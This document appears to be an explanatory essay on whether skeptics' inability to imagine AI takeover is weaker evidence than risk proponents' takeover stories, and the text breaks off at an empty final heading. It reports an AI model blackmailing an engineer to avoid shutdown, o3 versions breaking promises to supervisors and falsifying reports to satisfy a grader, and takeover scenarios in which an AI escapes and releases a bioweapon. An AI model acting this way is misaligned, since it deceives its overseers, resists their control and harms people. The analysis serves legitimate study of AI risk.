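# Whether being unable to imagine AI takeover deserves the same discount as imagining it

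## The charge of a double standard

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. People who build and study AI disagree about it. Risk proponents think it is a serious danger, while skeptics think it is very unlikely or not worth planning for. No takeover has ever happened, so much of the argument depends on what people can and cannot imagine. Risk proponents describe how a takeover might happen, and skeptics often answer that such a story proves little because people can imagine almost anything. Some skeptics also argue that a takeover is doubtful because they cannot see how a machine could want anything or come to dominate people.

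Skeptics respond to the takeover story by discounting it, meaning they give this kind of evidence less weight because it often misleads. Whether the same discount should apply to "I cannot see how" is less obvious than it looks. Philosophers have long argued over how closely what people can conceive matches what is possible, and probability theory bears on how much a failure to see something should count.

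### Andrew Ng's two letters

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped start the research group Google Brain and the online teaching company Coursera, made both moves within five months of 2023, in letters to readers of The Batch, the newsletter of his company DeepLearning.AI. That year, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who developed several of the techniques behind today's language models. A week later, in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, Ng admitted that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. "I don't understand how it can lead to human extinction," he wrote.

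In October, Ng wrote in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that he had asked people about their worries. They described a bad actor building a bioweapon with AI's help, and an AI system inadvertently wiping out humans, as humans have wiped out other species. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and wrote that they "boil down to 'it could happen.'" He said he could not prove that AI won't drive humans to extinction, but he also could not prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead space aliens to find us and do the same.

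If "it could happen" is a poor reason to expect extinction, is "I don't understand how it can happen" a poor reason not to expect it? What Ng wrote in October does not by itself undermine what he wrote in June. In October he objected to the step from "this could happen" to "this is a real danger", and someone can reject that step and still be honestly puzzled about how it would happen. In June he mostly treated his puzzlement as a reason to ask people. Puzzlement becomes a problem when someone uses it as a reason to disbelieve.

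That is closer to what happened in December. In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng wrote "I just don't get it" about extinction, said he saw no plausible path to it, and in the next sentence called such warnings sensationalist. A few lines later he wrote "it could happen" and mentioned aliens again. He also quoted the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on how images of a disaster lead people to overestimate its probability, but did not ask whether a lack of images might lead them to underestimate it.

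Ng's view has hardly changed since. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Nine days later Ng called the extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). Gary Marcus, a writer on AI who grants that it carries many real risks, also complained of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026).

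### The parity argument

To charge Ng with a double standard, a critic needs something that connects imagining a takeover with failing to imagine one. The argument can run like this:

1. Imagining a takeover is weak evidence that one will happen, because human imagination is unreliable.
2. Failing to imagine a takeover relies on the same faculty.
3. So failing to imagine a takeover is weak evidence that none will happen.

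According to this parity argument, anyone who discounts one side's evidence must also discount the other side's evidence of the same kind.

The skeptics themselves assert premise 1. Its strength depends on why takeover stories mislead, if they do, and on how often people who imagined a new danger or machine turned out to be right. The critic adds premise 2, which a skeptic can dispute. Forming an idea and failing to form one may be different exercises, and if so, a person could sensibly trust one and not the other.

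Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow, because "unreliable" is ambiguous. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is unreliable, and its ringing is weak evidence of fire, but its silence is still quite good evidence that there is no fire. If people really can imagine almost anything, then trying and failing to imagine something is unusual, and might count for more than the discount suggests. It might also count for very little, if the person gave up early or lacked some piece of knowledge. So a defender of the conclusion has to show that success and failure carry similar weight, and explain when a failed search is evidence that there is nothing to find.

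### What it takes to conceive of something

"Imagine" is a loose word here. Conceiving of a takeover means forming a coherent idea of a situation in which it happens, whether or not one pictures it. For example, people conceive of Germany winning the Second World War by thinking of certain armies winning certain battles and of what would have followed.

The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes positive conceivability, which is forming an idea of a situation in which a claim is true, from negative conceivability, which is the much easier matter of finding no contradiction in the claim. For example, Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone who has seen no proof either way will find no contradiction in the conjecture or in its denial, although one of the two must be impossible. Picturing a room of mathematicians announcing a proof isn't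 enough for positive conceivability, because the scene includes only strong evidence for the conjecture, and the mathematicians could still be wrong.

Seen this way, Ng's October complaint about vagueness is better than his critics might allow. Nobody had given him a detailed scenario, so on his account the worried people had only failed to find a contradiction, and he was right to want more. But a risk proponent who supplies the detail then faces the other complaint. A year later, in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Ng described scenarios in which AI decides to take over as "based less on science than science fiction". Both complaints can be fair when they are about different stories, but a skeptic who makes both should explain how much detail, and what kind, would count in a story's favor.

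Chalmers also distinguishes what a given person can conceive from what an ideal reasoner, with no limits of memory, attention or concepts, could conceive. He thinks that only ideal conceivability has a chance of tracking possibility perfectly. Actual people sometimes judge incoherent things to be coherent. The logician Gottlob Frege thought hard about a principle on which every property determines a set and found it coherent, until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it. People also fail to conceive of coherent things because they lack a concept or haven't thought for long enough. Every report of the form "I don't see any plausible path" describes what one person can conceive, so it takes further argument to get from Ng's report to a conclusion about AI.

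On the philosopher Stephen Yablo's account, I conceive of a claim if I can imagine a world that I take to make it true, and I find it inconceivable only if every world I can imagine seems to make it false. Often neither holds, because I can imagine plenty of worlds but can't tell whether the claim is true in them. The claim is then undecidable for me. Many people who say they can't imagine AI takeover may be in this position. For example, someone might imagine a future in which AI systems run the power grid, most companies and much of the army, but be unable to say whether people are still in charge.

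In the parity argument, an idea is inconceivable to someone who has tried to form it and failed. This sense is weaker than Yablo's and also covers his undecidable case. It does not require finding a contradiction in the idea.

Ng tried harder than many people on either side to see how AI could cause a catastrophe, which affects how much weight his failure deserves. In the June letter, he wrote that he had an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind because he respected some of the people who were worried, and he asked readers whom he should talk to. He talked to Hinton, among others, and recalled in *Does AI Understand the World?* that they agreed language models understand the world to some extent. Analytics India Magazine reported that both wanted AI researchers to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had on climate change. By December, Ng had, by his own account, spoken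 with many of the leading voices on catastrophic risk. He also asked the Senate to fund government agencies to list the steps that would lead to each catastrophe and estimate the odds, which could help others find the path he could not see.

### Possible and probable

Philosophers mostly discuss conceivability as a guide to possibility in a very broad sense. An object moving at a billion meters per second is conceivable, and perhaps possible in that sense, although the laws of physics forbid it. Little in the AI debate depends on this kind of possibility. An event can be possible without having a substantial chance of happening. Ng does not deny that extinction from AI is possible. He brings up aliens because he can't rule them out either, and nobody plans around them.

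So the dispute is about probability, and in the Senate statement Ng put a number on it. His recipe was to list the steps that a catastrophe needs, estimate the chance of each, and multiply. He applied it to an AI takeover that ends in extinction within the next 100 years:

- One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
- Other leading AI systems fail to identify it and stop it: less than 1 in 100.
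- The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone, for instance through nuclear weapons: less than 1 in 100.

The product is 1 in 10 million per century, or about one extinction from this cause every billion years. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, though he also wrote that he believed the risk was vanishingly small. The calculation covers only one route and counts only extinction, not a takeover that left people alive.

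He gave reasons at each step. Today's systems, he wrote, already know that people want them to obey laws and do no harm, and there are safeguards around nuclear weapons. But he also wrote that the failure of other systems to respond "seems unlikely to me", and that killing everyone seemed very hard even for a future AI. The parity argument has some force against these last two judgments. Someone who cannot think of a way around the safeguards will give a lower probability at that step than someone who can think of three. The probabilities are multiplied together, so if each of the three estimates is too low by a factor of ten, the answer is too low by a factor of a thousand, and the risk is 1 in 10,000.

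People on the other side are much further away than that. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). That is over a million times Ng's figure, for a period one-tenth as long. Both men accept that extinction is possible, so an argument only about whether it is possible leaves nearly all of this gap in place.

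### Four moves

Risk proponents also appeal to what they can and cannot imagine, but so far the charge of a double standard has been made against only one side. A person can succeed or fail at imagining either outcome, takeover or safe AI.

Arguments that imagine a takeover are familiar. Hinton warned in September 2026 that AI could derive subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people, even with no bad actor involved, as NDTV Profit also reported. At the same Senate forum as Ng, Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI.

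Skeptics imagine things going well. Ng told an audience in New Delhi in October 2026 that nobody can control airplanes perfectly, but engineers kept finding and fixing problems until they could control them pretty well, and that AI is now in the middle of the same process. Risk proponents often say they see no such process that would work for AI much smarter than people. A statement that Hinton and Bengio signed in October 2025 comes close to this view. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). But the statement is about a lack of consensus, so someone could sign it while having a fair idea of how to build superintelligence safely.

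| | Takeover | Safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Imagining it** | Risk proponents: an AI derives subgoals that lead it to get rid of people | Skeptics: engineers make AI safer step by step, as they did airplanes |
| **Failing to imagine it** | Skeptics: "I don't see any plausible path" | Risk proponents: no one has shown a way to control superintelligence |

Each side uses two of the four moves, one from each row. The simplest demand for parity compares moves within a row, where the evidence is plainly of the same kind. A skeptic who gives little weight to a story about takeover should give little weight to a story about steady engineering, insofar as it is only a story. A risk proponent who dismisses Ng's "I just don't get it" can't then rely heavily on not seeing how anyone would keep a superintelligence under control. Neither comparison needs the premise that imagining and failing to imagine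 rely on one faculty. The charge against Ng does, because it compares two moves in the same column, the takeover story he discounts and his own failure to find one plausible.

Parity also applies only to the part of a case that rests on what someone can or cannot imagine. The comparison with airplanes draws on a long engineering record, and its strength depends on whether AI resembles aviation in the ways that matter. In the same New Delhi talk, Ng called it ridiculous for a company to say that its product could wipe out humanity, "because technology just doesn't work that way". That claim needs evidence about how technology works, regardless of what Ng or anyone else can imagine.

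## What skeptics say they cannot conceive

Skeptics doubt AI takeover for different reasons, only some of which depend on what they can or cannot imagine. Their statements fall into four kinds: a simple report that they don't see how it could happen, a charge of conceptual confusion, an argument about where drives come from, and a complaint that nobody has described a mechanism. The same speaker often combines two of these, so identifying the part to which parity applies takes some care.

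### Four kinds of doubt

Ng's "I just don't get it" expresses puzzlement but gives no reason why a takeover couldn't happen. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, expressed similar puzzlement about sentient AI on Joe Rogan's podcast in December 2025. He said, "The concept of a machine having an experience—I'm not sure," according to Rude Vulture's *Nvidia CEO debunks fear that AI will become sentient*, and added that he didn't know what defines experience or why people have it. His puzzlement is evidence against machine experience only to the extent that he would have understood the idea if it were coherent.

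The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) claimed much more in *Why AI Will Save the World*, writing that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals" "because it's not alive," and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, quoted the passage as a summary of his case. Andreessen also called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "profound category error" (AIwire's *'AI Will Save the World' Says Marc Andreessen* (2023)). A category error is applying a concept to the wrong kind of thing, such as weight to the number seven. If Andreessen is right, the takeover story is confused, and no evidence about AI could support it.

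Showing that "a machine that wants" is a contradiction would be much stronger than failing to imagine one, because it would give a positive reason to reject the idea, and discounting imagination wouldn't weaken that reason. But Andreessen went on to explain that AI, unlike animals, has not had billions of years of evolution to prime it for the survival of the fittest. That is a causal argument, although he presents it as a conceptual one. A conceptual argument wouldn't depend on a machine's history, just as nobody needs to know the history of the number seven to see that it has no weight. If animals have wants because of evolution, though, machines lack them because of how they came about, and a machine with a different history might have them.

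Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, made the causal argument more clearly at a conference near Delhi in February 2026. He said people expect a superintelligence to dominate because humans are the only intelligent creatures they know. But humans, he argued, want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige, and their intelligence has little to do with it. "Machines will only desire domination if we hardwire it into them," he said, and he assumed nobody would (ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026)).

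The psychologist Steven Pinker had argued similarly in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He wrote that being smart is different from wanting something, and that humans combine intelligence with a competitive streak because natural selection is a competition. People can check these claims about psychology and evolution. For example, orangutans are clever and mostly solitary, so on LeCun's account they should care less about rank than chimpanzees do.

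The fourth kind is Ng's complaint that the arguments he heard were "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". A skeptic who says this may have no trouble imagining a takeover. The complaint is that risk proponents haven't explained how one would happen, and they can answer it by supplying a mechanism. Huang asked for more than a mechanism in July 2026, when he called the end-of-humanity claim "complete nonsense" and urged policymakers not to restrict AI over scenarios that have not materialized (Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*). Nobody can meet that demand in time, because if a takeover is a real danger, the scenario materializes when it is too late for policy.

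A skeptic who only reports being unable to imagine AI takeover is relying on inconceivability alone. Andreessen and LeCun also give reasons, so saying that imagination is unreliable doesn't answer them. A critic could answer Andreessen by finding something that has goals but isn't alive, and LeCun by finding causes of domination other than the one he names.

### Where inconceivability can hide

Most prominent skeptics seem to give causal reasons for their doubts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast, covering 1,943 conclusions. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and rarely about current facts. For example, LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible, agreed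 about the current state of the technology and treated extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

A long interview draws out reasons, so the podcast probably makes bare reports look rarer than they are. Koçak and colleagues also found that 76 percent of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise, and that speakers left about a third of their causal claims implicit. The researchers inferred the unstated premises by assuming that each speaker meant to be coherent.

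A skeptic's argument can rest on an unstated premise that he accepts only because he can't imagine an alternative. LeCun supports his claim that the human desire to dominate comes from social life. But to conclude that machines will desire domination only if people hardwire it, he has to rule out every other way they could come to desire it, and knowing where the human desire came from doesn't do that. If he rules the others out because he can't think of any, this part of his argument is a bare report of what he can't imagine, and it deserves the same discount as a report of imagining takeover. The same goes for Andreessen if he says that wanting requires life because he can't picture a lifeless thing that wants. Ng's complaint about vagueness also becomes a bare report if someone gives him a detailed mechanism and he still sees no plausible path but can't say which step fails.

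### Felt and functional wanting

Someone who wants coffee usually feels a pull toward it. They also act in ways that tend to get them coffee, such as going to a café if the kitchen has run out. The pull is felt wanting, the conscious experience of desire. The behavior is functional wanting, which reliably steers toward some outcome, with or without feeling.

A toaster has no feelings and doesn't pursue goals. If someone unplugs it, it does nothing to get toast made some other way. A chess program does pursue a goal, though few people think it feels anything. When its opponent blocks one attack, it finds another, and it does this well enough to beat every human player.

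Andreessen may well be right about felt wanting, although he would need an argument that only living things can feel. He is wrong about functional wanting, because chess programs already have goals in that sense and are not alive. His reassurance conflates the two. "It's not alive" is a reason to doubt that AI has felt wants, but the conclusion that it doesn't want to kill anyone is comforting only if it covers functional wants, because an AI that steered toward killing people would be just as dangerous if it felt nothing.

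Huang's "I'm not sure" was about experience, so it applies only to felt wanting. In the same conversation, he described AI as the ability to perceive, understand, plan and perform tasks, which is most of what functional wanting requires. Ng can evidently conceive of functional wanting too, since he assigned a probability to an AI system choosing a dangerous goal.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explains that a machine with a good model of the world could plan. People would specify a target state, and the machine would search for a sequence of actions that leads there. He thinks language models are bad at this, and he founded his own research program to do it better. So his doubts about takeover must be doubts that anyone will give a machine the wrong target, not doubts that machines will pursue targets.

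A skeptic may complain that no one has explained how a machine would come to want anything. The complaint is fair if wanting means feeling desire, since no one has explained how that arises even in humans. But functional wanting has several well-understood mechanisms. A program can search through possible moves, as chess programs do, or training can strengthen whatever behavior leads to a high score.

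### Domination as motive and as outcome

"Domination" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean a motive (the urge to be on top) or an outcome (ending up in control). Kudzu, a vine, has no urge to dominate, yet it has smothered large areas of the American South.

The forum post *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* separates "why-skeptics", who think a superintelligence wouldn't want to take over, from "how-skeptics", who think it couldn't. In a British poll the post cites, 35 percent of respondents who put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent said that AI wouldn't want to defeat humanity, and 34 percent said that it couldn't.

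LeCun's argument is good as far as the motive goes, since many brilliant people have no urge to dominate and no interest in running anything. Risk proponents mostly accept this, but reply that control is useful for almost any goal. Suppose a company puts an AI in charge of its deliveries, and the AI's only goal is for parcels to arrive on time. If someone switches it off, parcels will be late, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown. It also has a reason to get more trucks, money and computing power, and to make sure that no manager can give it a different job. A sufficiently capable AI could reach "take control" this way without any urge to dominate, which is the other route that LeCun's "only" leaves out.

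The reply shows that control would be useful to an AI, but more is needed to show that the AI would pursue it. The AI would have to plan far enough ahead to see the advantage and have a decent chance of succeeding, because a failed attempt would probably get it switched off. It would also have to put little weight on anything that taking control would damage. An AI whose goal is to deliver one parcel and then stop has much less to gain from control. One that also aims to obey its managers would lose something by disobeying them.

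LeCun has argued for years that engineers can design both objectives and guardrails into a machine, an approach he calls objective-driven AI. The machine would consider only plans that achieve its task and satisfy the guardrails. Taking over the company might still be the best way to deliver parcels on time, but the machine would not consider it, much as a chess program never considers moving a rook diagonally.

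If engineers can build this, the parcel example fails and the dispute becomes one about engineering. The rules of chess are short and complete, but a guardrail against harmful plans has to cover plans its designers never thought of. So LeCun's confidence depends partly on what designers can conceive, and a skeptic who distrusts imagination should notice that. The engineers also have to make sure the machine pursues the objective they meant, which is hard when the objective comes out of training and nobody writes it down.

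In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker found it absurd that an AI could be brilliant enough to take over the world yet stupid enough to cause havoc by misunderstanding what people asked for. But an AI could understand what people meant and still pursue something else. Pinker's own distinction between being smart and wanting something allows for this.

Other skeptical arguments concern the outcome and could hold even for an AI with bad goals. Huang told Rogan that a takeover was "extremely unlikely" because AI moves "a click ahead, not a galaxy ahead" (Ticong, 2025, *AI Isn't Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia's CEO Tells Rogan*). He argued that all the major companies advance at about the same pace, so no single system can get far ahead, and that powerful systems will check one another, as defenders do in cybersecurity. LeCun has made a similar argument about AI that tries to manipulate people. He expects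 everyone to have a personal AI assistant that is at least as smart as the attacker and will block the manipulation like a spam filter.

These are substantive causal arguments, but they assume that the AI systems doing the checking stay on humanity's side. If companies train their systems in similar ways on similar data, the systems may share faults. A hundred of them checking one another may then protect people little better than one would.

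In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun also said that even when AI systems are better than people at research, "we will still be their boss", because people use these tools to help themselves. Many managers direct people smarter than they are, but they can rely on contracts, payroll and the law if an employee stops cooperating. With AI, people would have to rely on whatever controls engineers have built. LeCun's prediction is therefore no stronger than the case for his guardrails.

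### What language models prefer

Two studies bear on whether today's language models have functional wants. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models' preferences are consistent with one another. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, so that a tendency to answer "A" would cancel out.

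Someone with muddled preferences will sometimes prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. A model that chose at random would do this in a quarter of triples. The largest models did it in less than 1 percent.

The researchers then tried to summarize each model's choices with a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number for how much the model values it. Because models sometimes change their answers, each outcome *o* had a bell curve of possible values, with mean μ(*o*) and variance σ²(*o*). The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

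P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When the means are far apart the choice is almost certain, and when the variances are large it is closer to a coin flip. The larger the model, the better this formula predicted its choices.

A model can have coherent preferences without functionally wanting anything, just as a film critic can rank 500 films consistently and never go to the cinema. Two further tests came closer to showing functional wanting. In one, Mazeika and colleagues asked the models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a museum. More than 60 percent of the time, the largest models named the option they valued most. The other test used 20 scenarios in which an early situation made a good or bad ending more likely. Larger models tended to value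 the early situation according to where it would probably lead, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. The parcel-delivering AI values trucks in the same way, for what they lead to. But both tests measured only stated preferences, because the models answered questions about what they would choose and nothing happened as a result.

The results on domination are mixed. Larger models mostly disliked outcomes that would give them coercive power, though some capable models were exceptions. That fits LeCun's view that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. But larger models were also more averse to futures in which their own values had changed, as one would expect if pursuing a goal gives a reason to protect it. The researchers add that this is not evidence that current models actively resist such changes. They also found that models'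 preferences grow more alike as the models become more capable, probably because companies train them on overlapping data. This counts against Huang's hope that AI systems will keep one another in check.

### What o3 did for its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines what models do. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's output and the training strengthens whatever scored well. A model trained this way might aim for what its developers intended, or for whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, nobody can tell which by watching the model.

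The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what the model believed about the grader. They started with four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training, and trained copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. For a second copy, the preferences were swapped. If both copies write in whichever style the grader prefers, then their choice of style depends on the grader's preference rather than the users'.

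They made 36 such copies of each version, covering three points of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the grader wasn't one of the two authorities, little changed during training.

The researchers then tested something more serious than style. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but could only finish the job by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

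| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended on what it thought the grader wanted. The gap between the two copies was 78 percentage points, compared with 16 early in training. If the model had simply had a habit of breaking promises, both copies would have broken them. This is close to a direct test of functional wanting, because the researchers changed the model's belief about the grader and its behavior changed to match. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

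The model's behavior also counts against the skeptics' causal argument. As far as anyone knows, nobody at OpenAI set out to make a model that gives more weight to the grader than to the company's own leadership. Someone could say that OpenAI hardwired this by accident when it rewarded high scores, but LeCun's reassurance works only if people hardwire nothing by accident. In one transcript, which the researchers describe as cherry-picked, a late copy recalled that OpenAI's leaders treat broken commitments as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would fail an honest answer, then made a promise and broke it. This conflicts with Pinker's assumption that an AI that understands people will do as they wish.

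LeCun could fairly answer that o3 is a language model, and that he is proposing a different design because he finds language models hard to control. The evidence also comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the trend was weaker and partly uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks. And a model can care about a grader without wanting control. Højmark and colleagues did not try to determine whether the model sought approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. Seeking approval as a means would be much closer to what risk proponents fear.

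### Imitating text

Skeptics explain behavior like this differently. In a test, the Anthropic model Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid a shutdown. When Rogan asked about it, Huang said the model "probably read somewhere" that people in such a position do this, according to Zuhair in *"An AI Doomsday Is Never Going to Happen", Says NVIDIA's Jensen Huang*. Huang thought the source was probably a novel and that the threat was no sign of consciousness.

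He may be right about where the behavior comes from, since language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains plenty of blackmail. But someone who learned blackmail from a novel can still blackmail people. Likewise, a model that reliably acts like a character who wants to stay switched on has that want in a functional sense, whether or not it is imitating.

Researchers can test the imitation reading. It suggests that a model will do what the characters in its texts do, and Højmark and colleagues made sure their invented documents described only what the authorities prefer, never how AI models respond. A skeptic can reply that the original training text is full of students who study for the exam and employees who please the boss, and that o3 was playing one of those. That is possible, but the early and late versions of o3 had learned from the same stories, and reinforcement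 learning came between them. So stories alone don't explain why the late version followed the grader so much more closely.

It remains a serious possibility that the models were imitating schemers, in which case they might not scheme reliably. An actor playing a burglar stops at the end of the scene, and a model imitating a schemer might likewise stop when the conversation no longer resembles a thriller. A takeover would require steering toward the same outcome for a long time and across many situations, and neither study tested whether models do that.

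Neither study measured whether models feel desire. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's preferences from its internal activity with a simple formula, but a chess program also stores numbers for how good each position is. They found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, but this doesn't establish that it has any wellbeing. These experiments can't rule out that o3 may have broken its promises without feeling any desire to please. Huang's "I'm not sure" is a reasonable answer to whether it felt any, though knowing wouldn't help the supervisor who received the promise.

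## Why vivid takeover scenarios are discounted

Skeptics have better reasons to discount takeover stories than that people can imagine almost anything. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. Imagining an event makes it seem likelier. The stories also borrow from fiction, and nobody can test them in advance. Each of these is a reason to distrust a person's sense that a takeover is plausible, and some are equally good reasons to distrust a sense that it is implausible.

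### Two takeover stories

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. OpenBrain's AI systems do more and more of its research, China steals one of them, and in late 2027 the staff find evidence that the newest system, Agent-4, has been working against them. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps going to stay ahead of China, and a few years later AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, it slows down and builds AI that people can control, which leaves a small group with enormous power.

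Kokotajlo and his coauthors meant AI 2027 as a forecast. They said they were aiming for accuracy, and they drew on trends, war games and comments from experts. They called the task impossible but thought it worth attempting, for the same reason that armies game out a war over Taiwan. They said that writing out the whole sequence made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed, and they invited people who disagreed to write their own scenarios.

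Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tell a different kind of story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. An AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it, gathers money and human helpers, and releases a virus that gives people cancer, so that the survivors depend on AI for treatments. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to go this way, but they think the ending is predictable, just as an amateur can be sure of losing to the chess program Stockfish without knowing which moves it will play.

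The same discount affects the two stories differently because they serve different purposes. *AI 2027* was a poor forecast if most of its details turn out wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares never predicted the details about Sable, so their case is no weaker if every one of them turns out wrong. But this also means the story can't add much to their case. It can show a doubtful reader at least one coherent way for a takeover to happen. A reader who finishes it thinking that a takeover is much more likely than before has probably been moved by the storytelling, unless one of the steps was new to them.

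### Detail and probability

Yudkowsky warned about this effect in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, long before he wrote the book. He explained that extra detail can make an event seem more plausible even though it necessarily makes the event less probable, and he invited readers to count the details in their favorite futurist's predictions.

The term comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85 percent chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is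 a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable than the first. In general, for any two claims *A* and *B*,

P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*A*)

and judging a conjunction ("*A* and *B*") more probable than one of its parts is the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman then tried to steer people away from this mistake, with limited success. When they asked which statement people would bet on to win $10, 56 percent still picked the feminist bank teller. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent made the mistake. They proposed that people judge how well a description fits Linda, and that adding feminism improves the fit.

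One objection is that people hear "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". So Tversky and Kahneman had another group rate each statement on a nine-point scale, which doesn't require reading the two as alternatives, and 82 percent still rated the conjunction higher. A better objection is that "probable" can mean something like "believable" in ordinary speech. The error becomes much rarer when people have to say how many individuals out of a hundred fit each description, so the word may cause at least some of the error. Readers have the same problem when they judge whether a takeover story is "plausible", which is an even more ambiguous word.

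The experiments closest to the AI debate concerned forecasts. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the probability of various events in 1983. That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some people judged an outcome alone, and others judged the same outcome together with a possible cause. These are the average estimates (geometric means):

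| Outcome in 1983 | Who judged it | Outcome alone | Added cause | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30 percent | Forecasters | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

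The professionals rated the break in relations more than three times as probable when the scenario also included an invasion that could cause it. Takeover stories include many such causes.

A worked example shows how much difference the arithmetic can make. Suppose a story needs ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. A reader who stops at any point will think that the next step will probably happen. But the chance of all ten is

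0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about 11 percent. Someone who judges the story by how believable its typical step is will overestimate it about sevenfold. The answer is also sensitive to small changes. If each step has a 70 percent chance, the whole story has less than a 3 percent chance.

This arithmetic is fair only if it leaves out steps that a takeover doesn't require. In *AI 2027*, China steals a model from OpenBrain, which makes the race tighter and the story better. If the theft fails, that version of the story is false, but a takeover could still happen. A skeptic who includes every event in the plot therefore underestimates the probability of a takeover.

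Long arguments have a similar weakness. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analyzed, pessimistic conclusions about AI rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. If every premise had a 90 percent chance of being true and the conclusion needed all of them, a pessimistic argument of average length would have a 54 percent chance of holding, and an optimistic one 56 percent. How the premises fit together matters more. LeCun's argument that catastrophic risks are manageable reaches its conclusion by three separate routes, so it can still hold if one fails. The premises of Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can control a superintelligence permanently all work together, so refuting one of them weakens the argument more.

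### Who made the mistake about the flood?

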